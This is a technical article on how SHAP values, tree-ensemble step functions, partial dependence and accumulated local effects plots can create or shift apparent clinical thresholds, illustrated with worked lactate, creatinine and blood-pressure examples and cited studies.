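Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, give the example of a cardiovascular disease model that adds a patient's cholesterol, measured relative to the recommended upper limit, to their fasting blood sugar. Cholesterol is spread evenly from −1 to 2 and blood sugar from 0 to 3. A patient with a value of 0 on both gets SHAP values of −0.5 for cholesterol and −1.5 for blood sugar, only because 0 is farther from the mean of blood sugar. The SHAP values for cholesterol cross zero at a cholesterol value of 0.5, which is above the recommended limit, so the cholesterol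 of a patient slightly over the limit would lower the prediction.

Published lactate thresholds are hard to interpret for this reason. *A generalizable and interpretable model for mortality risk stratification of sepsis patients* (2023) lists 2.5 mmol/L as one of the approximate thresholds from its SHAP dependence plots for intensive-care patients. If 2.5 is where the SHAP values turn positive, it could be close to the average for these patients, with no change in risk at that value.

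### Curves with bends, jumps and two crossings

In an additive model, a feature's SHAP values cross zero where the feature's curve equals its own average. This follows from the formula for additive models, which *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) also gives. The SHAP values average zero over the background patients, so unless the curve is flat, some patients have values above zero and others below. The zero-crossing rule therefore produces at least one threshold for every feature that affects an additive model's predictions.

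If risk has a real bend, SHAP values usually don't cross zero at the bend. Suppose lactate has no effect up to 2.0 mmol/L and adds 0.4 to the log-odds for each mmol/L above that. On the ward, 20% of patients are above 2.0, and the lactate of those patients averages 4.0. The curve's average is 0.2 × 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.16, which the curve reaches at 2.4 mmol/L, so the crossing is there. In intensive care, 60% are above 2.0, and their lactate averages 5.0. The curve's average is then 0.72, and the crossing is at 3.8, although the bend is still at 2.0. With a curve of this shape, the crossing is always above the bend, and it is farther above when the patients are sicker.

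The rule works better when the curve has a jump. If the curve is flat on both sides of a single jump, its average lies between the two levels, so SHAP values cross zero exactly at the jump in any cohort with patients on both sides. If the curve also slopes, they cross zero at the jump only when the average lies between the curve's levels just before and after the jump.

A U-shaped curve has two crossings, which are easily mistaken for the limits of a normal range. Let risk follow the parabola $g(x) = k(x-m)^2$, which is lowest at $m$. If the patients have mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the SHAP values cross zero at

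$$x = m \pm \sqrt{\sigma^2 + (\bar x - m)^2}$$

If risk follows a parabola with its lowest point at the patients' mean, the SHAP values cross zero one standard deviation on either side of that mean. The 2023 sepsis paper reports higher mortality at a mean systolic pressure below 90 or above 130 mmHg. A parabola with its lowest point at 110 would cross zero at those same values in patients with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 20. This doesn't show that the paper's values arose that way, but it does show that a curve can cross zero at two plausible clinical limits without a jump or bend at either.

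### Crossings that differ between patients

When features interact, each patient can have a different crossing. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds of patients aged 65 or older if their lactate is at least 2 mmol/L, and 1 to those of younger patients if it is at least 4. Half of the background patients are 65 or older. In both age groups, half have a lactate of at least 2 and a quarter have at least 4. The SHAP values for lactate are then:

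| Lactate (mmol/L) | Aged 65 or older | Under 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| 2 to below 4 | +0.31 | −0.06 |
| 4 or more | +0.56 | +0.69 |

SHAP values cross zero at 2 for older patients and at 4 for younger patients, so each group's crossing is correct in this example. But a line through the average of the dots crosses zero at 2, and a researcher who reported only that value would be wrong for the younger half of the patients.

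The younger patients' SHAP values also rise by 0.25 at a lactate of 2 mmol/L, although the model's predictions for them don't change there. This happens because the Shapley formula averages over both orders in which the two features can be added. When lactate is added before age, passing 2 mmol/L raises the average prediction by 0.5, because the patient might be old. Half of that rise goes into the SHAP value. A subgroup's SHAP values can therefore jump where only another subgroup's predictions change.

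### Which patients are in the background

The ward and intensive care have different patients, but researchers can also move the point where SHAP values cross zero while keeping the same model and explaining the same patients. Liu, Ning and colleagues tested this on the MIMIC-III database in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 21 measurements. In the data, 8.8% of patients died. The researchers computed SHAP values once with that death rate in the background data and once with a rate of 50%.

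The ranking of features changed somewhat, though the most and least important features stayed about the same. The researchers had marked 14 dots in the plot with the original background that did not fit the general pattern for their feature, such as an age value that went against the trend of higher risk with age. With the balanced background, 11 of the 14 fit the pattern. The researchers recommend balancing for this reason, though they identified the odd dots by eye.

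They did not compare zero crossings, but the linear formula shows how balancing would shift them. Suppose mean lactate is 2.8 mmol/L among survivors and 5.0 among patients who died. If 8.8% of the background patients died, the background mean is 3.0 mmol/L, and the SHAP values cross zero there. If 50% died, the crossing moves to 3.9. A balanced background may produce a tidier plot, but its zero is the average of a group in which half the patients die, which few hospitals have.

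*RelShap* (2026) describes the choice of reference data as having negligible impact when the choice is between the training data and the full dataset and both have the same distribution. That doesn't apply to a background with 50% deaths, which is skewed on purpose, and the paper names a shifted or heavily skewed background as the real problem.

SHAP values can change even when the backgrounds are random samples of the same patients. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly computed SHAP values for the same people and the same trained model, each time with a new random background of 100 rows, a size common in the software's tutorials. On a large credit dataset, with a neural network, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On a small diabetes dataset, it stayed the same in about 96% of runs. The SHAP values themselves changed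 little, but features with similar values could easily swap ranks. Hwang and colleagues caution that part of the variation may come from the algorithm's random choice of feature combinations, not from the background.

Their study is about rankings, and a small shift matters less for a steep curve than for a shallow one. For the lactate example, though, the uncertainty is easy to calculate. If lactate in intensive care has a standard deviation of 2.0 mmol/L, the mean of 100 random patients has a standard error of 0.2. The crossing would fall between 2.6 and 3.4 mmol/L in about 95% of such samples, even though the model and the hospital stay the same. With 1,000 patients, the range would narrow to about 2.9 to 3.1.

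Analysts often avoid this variation by summarizing the background with a few cluster centers. Hwang and colleagues found that this makes runs more repeatable but can move the results away from those computed with the full training data. On the credit dataset, the average distance from the full-data values was about three to eight times as large as with random samples. They regard the background as part of the definition of a SHAP value, so changing the background changes what the value measures.

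Many clinical papers use tree ensembles, for which the SHAP software does not require a background. If the user supplies none, the software can use the path-dependent method, and the training data then determine where zero lies. This could matter for *Metabolomics and Machine Learning Uncover 5′-Methylthioadenosine as a Metabolic Indicator* (2026), which defines a metabolite's cutoff as the point where a fitted curve crosses zero. The researchers explain predictions for 61 real patients and leave out the synthetic patients they had generated. But if the synthetic patients were in the training data and the researchers supplied no background, those patients still helped to determine the cutoff.

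### Marginal and conditional SHAP values

Marginal SHAP fills in absent features with values from all background patients, while conditional SHAP uses only values expected in patients who share the known features. If a patient's heart rate is known to be very high, the conditional method fills in lactate values typical of patients with very high heart rates. Chen and colleagues call the two versions interventional and observational. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* points out that KernelSHAP, the general-purpose algorithm, approximates the marginal version.

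In a linear model the conditional version can give every patient a different crossing, even without an interaction. Take two features that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for a patient's distances from the means in standard deviations, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the change in log-odds per standard deviation. Working through both orders gives

$$\phi_1 = a_1d_1 + \tfrac12\rho\,(a_2d_1 - a_1d_2)$$

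The first term is the marginal SHAP value. The second involves the other feature and is zero when the two features are uncorrelated. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) gives the general version, in which each SHAP value can depend on how far every feature is from its mean. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) also finds that correlation changes the values in linear models with normal inputs.

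In the intensive care example, lactate has a mean of 3.0 mmol/L, a standard deviation of 2.0 and a slope of 0.4 per mmol/L, or 0.8 per standard deviation. If heart rate also adds 0.8 per standard deviation and its correlation with lactate is 0.5, the SHAP value for lactate crosses zero at a different point for each heart rate. It crosses at 3.8 mmol/L for a patient whose heart rate is two standard deviations above the mean, and at 2.2 for a patient two standard deviations below. Patients with a fast heart rate tend to have high lactate, so for them a reading of 3.0 is lower than expected and brings the prediction down. A line through the average of the dots would still cross zero at 3.0.

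Conditional SHAP values can yield a threshold for a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 participants in later NHANES surveys to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index (BMI). BMI's marginal SHAP values were therefore zero, but its conditional values were not, because BMI is correlated with features in the model. Setting $a_1$ to zero in the two-feature formula leaves $\tfrac12\rho a_2d_1$, which crosses zero at the mean of the unused feature.

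Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values should depend on the purpose. In a lending model, changing the features with the highest marginal values lowered applicants' predicted risk of default more than changing those with the highest conditional values. In a simulated search for 40 genes that affected a drug response, using conditional values identified more of them. They therefore call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". Ter-Minassian and colleagues object to both labels because marginal values also depend on the cohort, as the cholesterol example shows, and conditional values cannot reflect the data if the model predicts poorly. Their objection seems right for zero crossings, since both kinds of value measure distance from a cohort's average.

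### Probability and log-odds

The crossing can also move when a researcher switches the vertical axis from log-odds to probability. Suppose that lactate is the only feature, that half of the patients have a lactate of 1 mmol/L and half have 5, and that the predicted log-odds are −3 at a lactate of 3 and rise by 0.4 per mmol/L. In log-odds, the SHAP values cross zero at the mean lactate, 3.0. In probability, the two groups have predicted risks of 2.2% and 10.0%, which average 6.1%, and the SHAP values cross zero where the predicted risk equals that average, at a lactate of about 3.7. At a lactate of 3.3, the SHAP value is therefore positive in log-odds but negative in probability.

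Kumar and Chandran (2021) studied the same effect with two independent, normally distributed features in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*. When the average log-odds are above zero, a patient who is average on both features has SHAP values of zero in log-odds but positive ones in probability. For an uncommon outcome, such as death in most hospital datasets, the probability values are negative instead, and the crossing for a feature that raises risk tends to move above the mean. The crossing also differs between patients in probability, because patients with the same value of a feature can have different SHAP values for it, even though the model is additive in log-odds.

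Kumar and Chandran simulated a million patients to see how often a SHAP value has different signs on the log-odds and probability scales. When the features' contributions to the log-odds had standard deviations of 2 and 1, the signs differed for 6.45% of points if the average log-odds were 0, and for 10.71% if they were 1. With standard deviations a hundred times smaller, the signs almost never differed, because the conversion from log-odds to probability is nearly a straight line over a narrow range.

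By default, the SHAP software explains a tree model's raw output, which is log-odds for an XGBoost classifier and usually a probability for a random forest. Two papers that apply the same rule to the same patients could report different thresholds if they used different kinds of model.

### What a crossing can tell a clinician

In an additive model with marginal SHAP values, the crossing still marks the value at which a feature starts or stops raising predictions above this cohort's average. The lactate crossing of 3.0 separates the intensive-care patients whose lactate raises their predicted risk, relative to the average there, from those whose lactate lowers it. That comparison is useful to a doctor who wants to know why the model ranks one patient above another, or who has to decide which of the unit's patients to see first. Finding the crossing also requires less judgment than looking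 for a sharp rise by eye, and two analysts with the same additive model, background data and scale will find the same crossing.

Ter-Minassian and colleagues recommend choosing the reference patients to suit the clinical question. For example, a team that wants to know how far lactate raises a patient's prediction above that of a healthy person could use healthy adults as the background instead of the whole cohort. In a linear model, the SHAP values for lactate would then cross zero at the healthy adults' mean lactate.

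Some versions of SHAP replace the background patients with a single reference value for each feature. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes this version as efficient but highly sensitive to the reference chosen. For a linear model, the SHAP value is the slope times the difference between the patient's value and the reference, so if a team sets the lactate reference to 1.0, the SHAP values will cross zero at 1.0.

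## Can the fitted model create a jump that is not in the patients?

The steepest-rise rule depends on the fitted model, though not on where zero lies. Many clinical threshold papers use tree ensembles, whose predictions can only change in steps. Some of those steps reflect a jump in patients' risk, and others approximate a gradual change.

### How a straight line becomes a staircase

Suppose that lactate is spread evenly between 0 and 10 mmol/L, and that the risk of death rises in a straight line from zero, by 2 percentage points per mmol/L. A tree with a single split divides the patients into two groups. The best split is the one with the smallest squared error. Banerjee and McKeague (2007), in *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees*, use the fact that at the best split $d$, the true risk $f(d)$ is halfway between the average risks of the two groups:

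$$f(d) = \tfrac12\big(\text{average risk below } d + \text{average risk above } d\big)$$

Suppose risk rises in a straight line from 0% at 0 mmol/L to 20% at 10 mmol/L, patients' values are spread evenly over that range, and a tree splits the patients once, at $d$. At the best split, the risk is halfway between the two groups' average risks. Otherwise the patients just on one side of the split would fit better in the other group. Each group's average risk is the risk at the middle of its range, which is $d/2$ for the lower group and $(d+10)/2$ for the upper. Because the line is straight, $d$ must be halfway between these two values, so $d = d/2 + 2.5$ and the best split is at 5 mmol/L. The tree predicts a risk of 5% below 5 mmol/L and 15% above it, a jump of 10 percentage points, although the patients' risk rises steadily through that value.

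If lactate runs only from 0 to 6, the equation becomes $d = d/2 + 1.5$ and the best split is at 3. Two hospitals where lactate has the same relation to death would therefore get thresholds of 5 and 3. Real laboratory values usually bunch at the low end and have a long upper tail. If lactate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2.0, the best split is at about 3.2, with about a fifth of patients above it.

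When risk is U-shaped, the best single split may have no natural interpretation. Banerjee and McKeague give the example of a parabola with its lowest point at 0 and predictor values spread evenly from −1 to 1, where splits at −0.71 and +0.71 are equally good. They advise against using a single split unless there is reason to expect a trend in one direction.

Ecologists studying the Everglades had treated split points as the level of phosphorus pollution at which ecological damage begins, and Banerjee and McKeague wanted margins of error for these split points that hold when the true curve is smooth. On a smooth curve, the error in the split's location shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data. If there is a real jump, halving it takes only about twice as much. Methods that assume a real jump therefore give misleadingly narrow margins when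 the curve is smooth.

### How boosting shrinks the steps

A boosted model keeps only part of each tree's jump, because it multiplies the tree's output by a learning rate, say 0.1, and fits the next tree to the remaining errors. In the lactate example with values from 0 to 10, the first tree then adds a jump of 1 percentage point, rather than 10 points, at a lactate of 5. This slightly reduces the errors on both sides of 5, so the best second split moves to about 4.5 or, equally good, 5.5, and adds a jump of 0.9 points. With several hundred trees and plenty of patients, the steps spread over the whole range and look much like the straight line.

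A random forest gets a similar result by averaging trees that split at slightly different values. Some steps remain, and *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing* (2025) proposes smoothing them tree by tree.

Removing the remaining steps would improve the model's accuracy only slightly. In the lactate example, one split captures 75% of the variation in risk, and ten equal steps capture 99%. A model can therefore predict well and still have visible jumps.

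### Large steps where patients are few

Boosting corrects an oversized step only if nearby patients' outcomes contradict it. Suppose an interval contains three patients, each with a 12% risk of death. There is a 68% chance that all three survive and the interval looks very safe. Otherwise at least one dies, and the observed death rate is at least 33%, almost three times the true risk. With 300 patients in the interval, the observed rate would usually be between 8% and 16%. Software settings can limit how much a few patients affect the model, but on the plot a step based on three patients looks the same as one based on 300.

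Sparse data can also create a plateau. A tree ensemble's predictions stay constant beyond its last split, and its settings often prevent splits that would leave too few patients on one side. The curve then levels off near the end of the range even if risk keeps rising. This could explain some published plateaus, such as the one Ren and colleagues report for urea at 30 mmol/L.

Testing whether a model can create a jump requires data for which the true curve is known. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) made such data from 24,508 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-II, an earlier edition of the MIMIC databases. They kept the patients' real measurements but generated new outcomes from a GAM built with splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces, so the true curve for systolic pressure was smooth. They then fitted two tree-based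 GAMs to the new outcomes, and both had an abrupt jump at 225 mmHg and a drop at 175 mmHg.

Both models were also averages over many resamples of the patients, so averaging does not reliably remove a false jump. One likely reason is that every resample draws on the same few people with extreme blood pressures.

When Chang and colleagues used the real outcomes, the tree-based curves dipped near 175, 200 and 225 mmHg. They attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above round numbers. That may be right, but their simulated outcomes included no such effect, and the curves still changed abruptly at two of the three values.

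### Ten thousand models that predict equally well

A fitted model is one of many that the same data would support. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, studied the whole collection, called the Rashomon set. It contains every model of a given type whose loss is at most a chosen amount, such as 1%, above the lowest possible. Their loss combines prediction error with penalties for large steps and for many steps.

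Zhong and colleagues used GAMs that divide each feature into intervals and give each interval its own height. Each model is therefore a list of heights, and the good models fill a region around the best one. They approximated this region by an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval, and could then draw any number of good models from it.

The oxygenation ratio compares the oxygen pressure in a patient's arteries with the share of oxygen in the air they breathe, and a low ratio means that the lungs are working badly. In the model fitted to MIMIC-II, the predicted risk of death dropped sharply near a ratio of 330. The method was applied to this dataset because the drop looked suspicious. The predicted risk also jumped down there in 7,012 of 10,000 sampled models. In some of the other 2,988, it jumped up.

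The interval contained about 0.012% of the data, or three patients, so the model can put the curve at almost any height there. As a rough calculation, moving one patient's log-odds by 2 changes that patient's prediction error by at most 2, so moving all three changes the average error over 24,508 patients by at most about 0.00024. A good model of these data has an average error of around 0.3, and a 1% tolerance on that error allows a change of about 0.003, more than ten times as much.

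Test accuracy does not help choose between them. The best model had an AUC of 0.803 on test data, and sampled models within 1% of the lowest loss averaged 0.802. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it.) Zhong and colleagues also specified a curve without the dip and found that it was in the set.

The 70% is not the probability that the dip is real, because the researchers drew models evenly from the ellipsoid, regardless of how plausible each one was. A different tolerance could also change the share. Another cause they mention is that someone had filled in missing ratios with the average value. That would put a large group of patients at one exact value, so the nearly empty interval presumably lies next to it.

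Broad trends can be much more stable. Using data on 768 women tested for diabetes, Zhong and colleagues compared two good models, the one that relied most on blood glucose and the one that relied least. Predicted risk rose with glucose in nearly the same way in both.

*Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) applies the idea to PD plots by averaging the curves of all the good models and adding a band that shows how much they differ. In its example on building energy efficiency, a sharp drop at a surface area of about 680 appeared in both the average curve and the best model's curve, and the band widened only slightly after the drop. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) describes agreement across the good models as strong evidence that an effect comes from the underlying phenomenon and not from one model's architecture.

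Models of a similar kind can agree on a threshold that isn't real. In the blood-pressure simulation, the two tree-based GAMs both showed a jump that did not exist. Disagreement between good models is a strong reason to doubt a threshold, but agreement is weaker evidence for one, because models trained on the same patients can share the same error.

### Erratic curves from 68,345 patients

More data should help with sparse intervals, but it does not always make the curves sensible. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained XGBoost on American registry data from 68,345 men who had surgery or radiation for prostate cancer. They used the model to predict ten-year survival after treatment and tested it on another 17,087 patients.

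They also asked five clinicians how each feature should affect survival if all the others stayed the same. They used the answers and further discussion to choose nine features for which a higher value should never improve survival, including age, tumor stage and PSA, a protein in the blood that often rises with prostate cancer. The PD curves did not follow this pattern. Predicted survival went up and down erratically as tumor stage, PSA and one of the two Gleason grades (which describe how abnormal the cancer cells look) increased.

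The researchers then trained a second model, constrained so that predicted survival could never increase as any of those nine features rose. The erratic movements disappeared, and the AUC was 0.77 for both models. A reader who took thresholds from the first model's curves would have relied on details that did not measurably improve its accuracy.

When Vallon and colleagues forced the nine curves to go up instead of down, performance was worse at every training size they tried. The downward constraint therefore did not succeed merely because any shape would fit the data. The data clearly supported the downward trend but not the reversals.

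Sparse data can't fully explain the reversals, because they occurred where patients were plentiful as well as where they were few. Vallon and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including errors in the data and the way they selected patients, but do not claim to know which was responsible. They also found reversals in a neural network trained on the same data, though its curve for tumor stage was very different.

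A monotonic constraint prevents the model's predictions from reversing direction as a measurement rises, but the model is still a tree ensemble, so its predictions can drop suddenly at one value. The constraint also relies on the clinicians being right about the direction. If treatment really does make patients with a worse measurement do better, the constrained model can't show it.

Clinicians may not notice the problem when they look at explanations of individual predictions. Vallon and colleagues showed six clinicians pairs of SHAP bar charts for 216 patients in total. One chart in each pair came from a constrained model and the other from an unconstrained model, each trained on only 400 patients. The clinicians preferred the constrained model 47.7% of the time, about as often as expected by chance, although they chose it more often when the two explanations differed more.

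### Four sources of error

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, worked out how far a plotted PD or ALE curve can be from the true one, and why. Imagine repeating a whole study many times, with new patients and a newly trained model each time. At any value of the feature, the average squared error of the curve is

$$(\text{model bias} + \text{estimation bias})^2 + \text{model variance} + \text{estimation variance}$$

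| Source of error | How it arises | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Model bias | The models are wrong in the same direction on average | A type of model that suits the true curve |
| Estimation bias | The patients used to draw the curve also trained the model; for ALE, intervals are also too wide or empty | Held-out patients; for ALE, finer intervals with patients in each |
| Model variance | New training patients give a different model | More training patients, or averaging several models |
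| Estimation variance | The curve averages over a limited number of patients | More patients in the average |

The estimation variance of PD at a given feature value is the variance between patients' ICE curves at that value, divided by the number of patients. If the feature has no interactions in the model, the ICE curves are parallel and a single patient is enough to give the curve's shape. ALE depends more on sample size because, with $n$ patients in $K$ equally filled intervals, each average uses only $n/K$ patients.

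Some published error bands cover only the estimation variance. Vallon and colleagues drew a band of two standard errors around the mean prediction for their test patients. With 17,087 patients, such a band can't extend more than 0.8 percentage points either side of the curve, however much the curve would change with a new training sample. A jump can therefore look very precise on such a plot even if other fits would not show it.

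Heiß and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data from three known formulas, with 1,250 or 10,000 observations. They fitted spline GAMs and XGBoost, once with well-tuned settings and once with settings chosen to overfit, and repeated each setup 30 times. They drew the curves in three ways: from the training data, from a held-out fifth of the data, and by cross-validation. For cross-validation, they trained five models, each on four fifths of the data, drew each model's curve from the remaining fifth, and averaged the five curves.

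These are the variances of the PD curve for one feature, with XGBoost and 1,250 observations:

| Data used for the curve | Overfitted model | Well-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.086 | 0.022 |
| Held-out fifth | 0.112 | 0.028 |
| Cross-validation | 0.046 | 0.019 |

Model variance accounted for 0.083 of the 0.086 for the overfitted model on its training data. Tuning the model or averaging several models would therefore have helped, but drawing the curve from more patients would hardly have made a difference. This is also why refitting is a useful check on a threshold.

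Heiß and colleagues conclude from their simulations that training data are usually safe for PD and ALE plots, though many analysts avoid using them because the model may have overfitted to those patients. The extra bias in the PD curves was negligible, even for the overfitted models. Holding out a fifth of the data did more harm than good because it left fewer observations for both training and the curve, and the smaller sample affected ALE more than PD. They consider cross-validation a good alternative, particularly if the model may be overfitted.

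Neither choice removes model bias. In the formula where two features had a correlation of 0.9, the held-out PD curve of the tuned XGBoost model had a squared error of 0.30 for the first feature with 1,250 observations and still 0.18 with 10,000, nearly all of it bias. The tuned spline GAM's errors were 0.009 and 0.002. If every refit has the same bias, the curves will be similar but all wrong.

None of the study's three formulas contains a jump, and the reported errors are averages over about 100 points on each curve. A false jump at one or two points would barely change such an average, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often false jumps occur.

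### Are smoother models safer?

A smooth model avoids the steps that trees make out of slopes, and it works well when the true curve is smooth. *Random Planted Forest* (2020) compares several methods on 40 simulated datasets of 500 observations, in which two of 30 features affect the outcome along sine curves. The spline GAM clearly performed best. XGBoost did worse at the peaks and troughs, which it flattened.

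But a smooth model can't represent a real jump. It replaces the jump with a slope that starts below the true threshold and ends above it, so a researcher who takes the start of the rise as the threshold will set it too low. Chang and colleagues found this problem in the oxygenation ratio. The filled-in averages put a group of low-risk patients at exactly 332, and the tree-based GAM had a sharp drop there. The spline GAM could not follow the drop, so its curve was distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range.

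The smooth curve hides this drop, which a researcher would want to find because it comes from record-keeping and not from disease. The AUCs gave little indication of the problem, at 0.828 for the spline GAM and 0.834 for the tree-based GAM.

Chang and colleagues also measured how closely each type of GAM recovered known curves, using outcomes generated in five ways, some smooth and some jumpy. They scored each type from 0 to 100, took its worst result on each of six datasets, and averaged those results. XGBoost scored 52, the other main tree-based GAM 38 and splines 35. Accuracy was also a more misleading guide to curve recovery for splines than for any other type. The researchers acknowledge that their datasets were fairly large and that smoothing may be more useful in small ones. Many clinical threshold studies are small, so the case for using smooth models in them is probably stronger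 than these scores suggest.

Smooth models can also produce false bends. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) reports spline curves with steep slopes and sharp bends in regions that contain no data, for example in a model of concrete strength. The paper leaves open whether such shapes are errors or reasonable extrapolation. The distinction hardly matters for a clinical threshold, because no patient's outcome supports the bend in either case.

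Fitting both kinds of model to the same patients is more informative than fitting only one. If the tree ensemble's curve jumps where the spline model's curve rises steeply, and there are many patients on both sides, the jump is probably not just a product of the trees' steps. If the spline model's curve has a steady slope there, the jump may be false or the spline may have smoothed over a real one, and you can't tell which from the plots.

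A model can also combine a smooth curve with a jump. For age, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests a smooth curve plus a separate term that switches on around retirement age. The size of that term is a direct estimate of the jump. Researchers have to choose where the jump goes by hand, and the estimate is most convincing if they chose before looking at the plot.

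## Can correlated, interacting or missing measurements produce a false threshold?

A model that predicts outcomes well can still produce a plot with a false threshold. PD plots and marginal SHAP values use predictions for combinations of measurements that few or no patients have. Averaging over patients can also hide subgroups with different thresholds. Researchers often replace missing measurements with a typical value, and the model then learns a change in risk at that value.

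### High creatinine with normal urea

The kidneys remove both creatinine and urea, so patients with a high level of one usually have a high level of the other. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients have normal urea and log-odds of death of −3, and the other 500 have high urea and log-odds of −1. Creatinine has no effect on the risk of death. Only four patients with normal urea have a creatinine above 1.8 mg/dL, and by chance one of them dies, which gives a death rate of 25%, or about −1 in log-odds. A tree ensemble may therefore learn to predict −1 for anyone with normal urea and creatinine above 1.8.

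This mistake affects only four of the real patients' predictions, but the PD plot makes it look as if it applied to the whole cohort. At a creatinine of 3.0, the average includes a prediction of −1 for each of the 500 patients with normal urea, so the PD curve is −2 below 1.8 mg/dL and −1 above it.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) demonstrated the problem with simulated data. Each dataset had 200 observations of two features that were nearly equal in every observation, and the outcome was the first feature plus the square of the second. When Apley fitted a tree with 100 leaves, the PD curve for the first feature was much too high at low values because the tree overestimated the outcome for combinations of a low first feature and a high second one, which never occurred in the data.

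Apley then added noise to the outcome and fitted neural networks to 50 new datasets. The networks explained about 97% of the variation in the outcome, which is as much as any model could, yet many of their PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Good test accuracy can't rule out this problem, because the combinations missing from the training data are also missing from the test data.

SHAP plots can have the same fault. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, note that marginal SHAP values also need predictions far outside the data when features are highly correlated. In the kidney example, the model ignores creatinine if urea is high. But for a patient with high urea, creatinine's SHAP value is still about 0 below 1.8 mg/dL and about 0.5 above it, because half of the background patients have normal urea.

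Tree ensembles may extrapolate less extremely than other models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) notes that their predictions outside the data stay within the range of values learned from the data, which should keep PD curves close to the right scale, though the paper did not test this directly. But a curve on the right scale can still have the wrong shape. In the kidney example, the jump is false even though every prediction is either −3 or −1.

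### Changing a PD curve on purpose

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, showed how far predictions outside the data can change a PD curve. They trained a classifier to recognize combinations of values unlike those in the real data. They then replaced the model's predictions for those combinations with numbers that produced the PD curve they wanted, and kept the original predictions for all others.

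Altering a model to produce misleading PD curves worked even when the features were only weakly correlated. In one simulation, each pair of six features had a correlation of 0.3, which is hard to see on a scatter plot. The first feature raised the outcome and the sixth had no effect, but Xin and colleagues aimed for a flat PD curve for the first and a steep rise for the sixth. The resulting curves were somewhat bent but misleading in the intended way, and the altered model kept the original prediction for 92% of held-out observations.

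The experiment shows that a PD curve can mislead even when every pair of features has a low correlation, because many weak correlations together can leave a lot of combinations without data. It doesn't measure how often PD curves mislead in practice. Clinical researchers have no obvious reason to manipulate their own plots, and an ordinary model is unlikely to make such extreme predictions by accident.

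### How accumulated local effects work

One way to avoid unrealistic combinations is to average predictions over only the patients whose creatinine is close to each value. Apley calls the result a marginal plot and warns that it mixes the effects of correlated features. In the kidney example, urea alone would make the plot rise from −3 at low creatinine, where everyone has normal urea, to −1 at high creatinine, where everyone has high urea.

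ALE also uses only nearby patients, but it compares two predictions for the same patient, so the effects of the other features cancel out:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with equal numbers of patients.
2. For each patient in an interval, make one prediction with the feature at the interval's lower end and one with it at the upper end. Leave the other features as recorded, and subtract the first prediction from the second.
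3. Average these differences over the patients in the interval.
4. Starting from the lowest interval, add up the averages.
5. Shift the curve so that its mean over the patients is zero.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in I_k}\Big[f\big(z_k,\, x^{(i)}_{\setminus j}\big) - f\big(z_{k-1},\, x^{(i)}_{\setminus j}\big)\Big] - c$$

where interval $I_k$ runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$ and holds $n_k$ patients, $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$, and $c$ is the shift. Here is the calculation for the kidney example with five intervals:

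| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Patients with normal urea | Patients with high urea | Average difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 to 1.6 | 90 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 to 2.4 | 10 | 190 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2.4 to 6.0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0.1 |

In the fourth interval, the predictions of the ten patients with normal urea rise by 2 and the other 190 stay the same, so the average difference is 0.1. The ALE curve rises by a tenth as much as the PD curve. The model's mistake still affects the ALE curve, but only in proportion to the share of patients near 1.8 mg/dL who have normal urea.

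In Apley's 50 simulated datasets, the ALE curves were close to the truth every time. ALE also did much better in the simulation by Heiß and colleagues with a correlation of 0.9, where the squared error of the tuned XGBoost model's held-out curve was 0.047, compared with 0.30 for PD. (They compared each curve with its own true version.)

### Too few patients in an interval

ALE needs enough patients in every interval. Suppose we divide the 1,000 kidney patients into 50 intervals of 20 patients each. If the interval around 1.8 mg/dL contains one patient with normal urea, the curve rises there by 0.1, and if it contains three, by 0.3. Wider intervals give steadier averages, but we can't tell where in an interval a jump occurs. From the table, we can tell only that the rise lies between 1.6 and 2.4 mg/dL.

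Heiß and colleagues measured this instability too. Next to the XGBoost variances already given for PD, this table shows those for ALE, with each curve drawn at 100 points:

| Model and data used for the curve | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned, training data | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| Well-tuned, held-out fifth | 0.028 | 0.094 |
| Overfitted, training data | 0.086 | 1.02 |
| Overfitted, held-out fifth | 0.112 | 4.66 |

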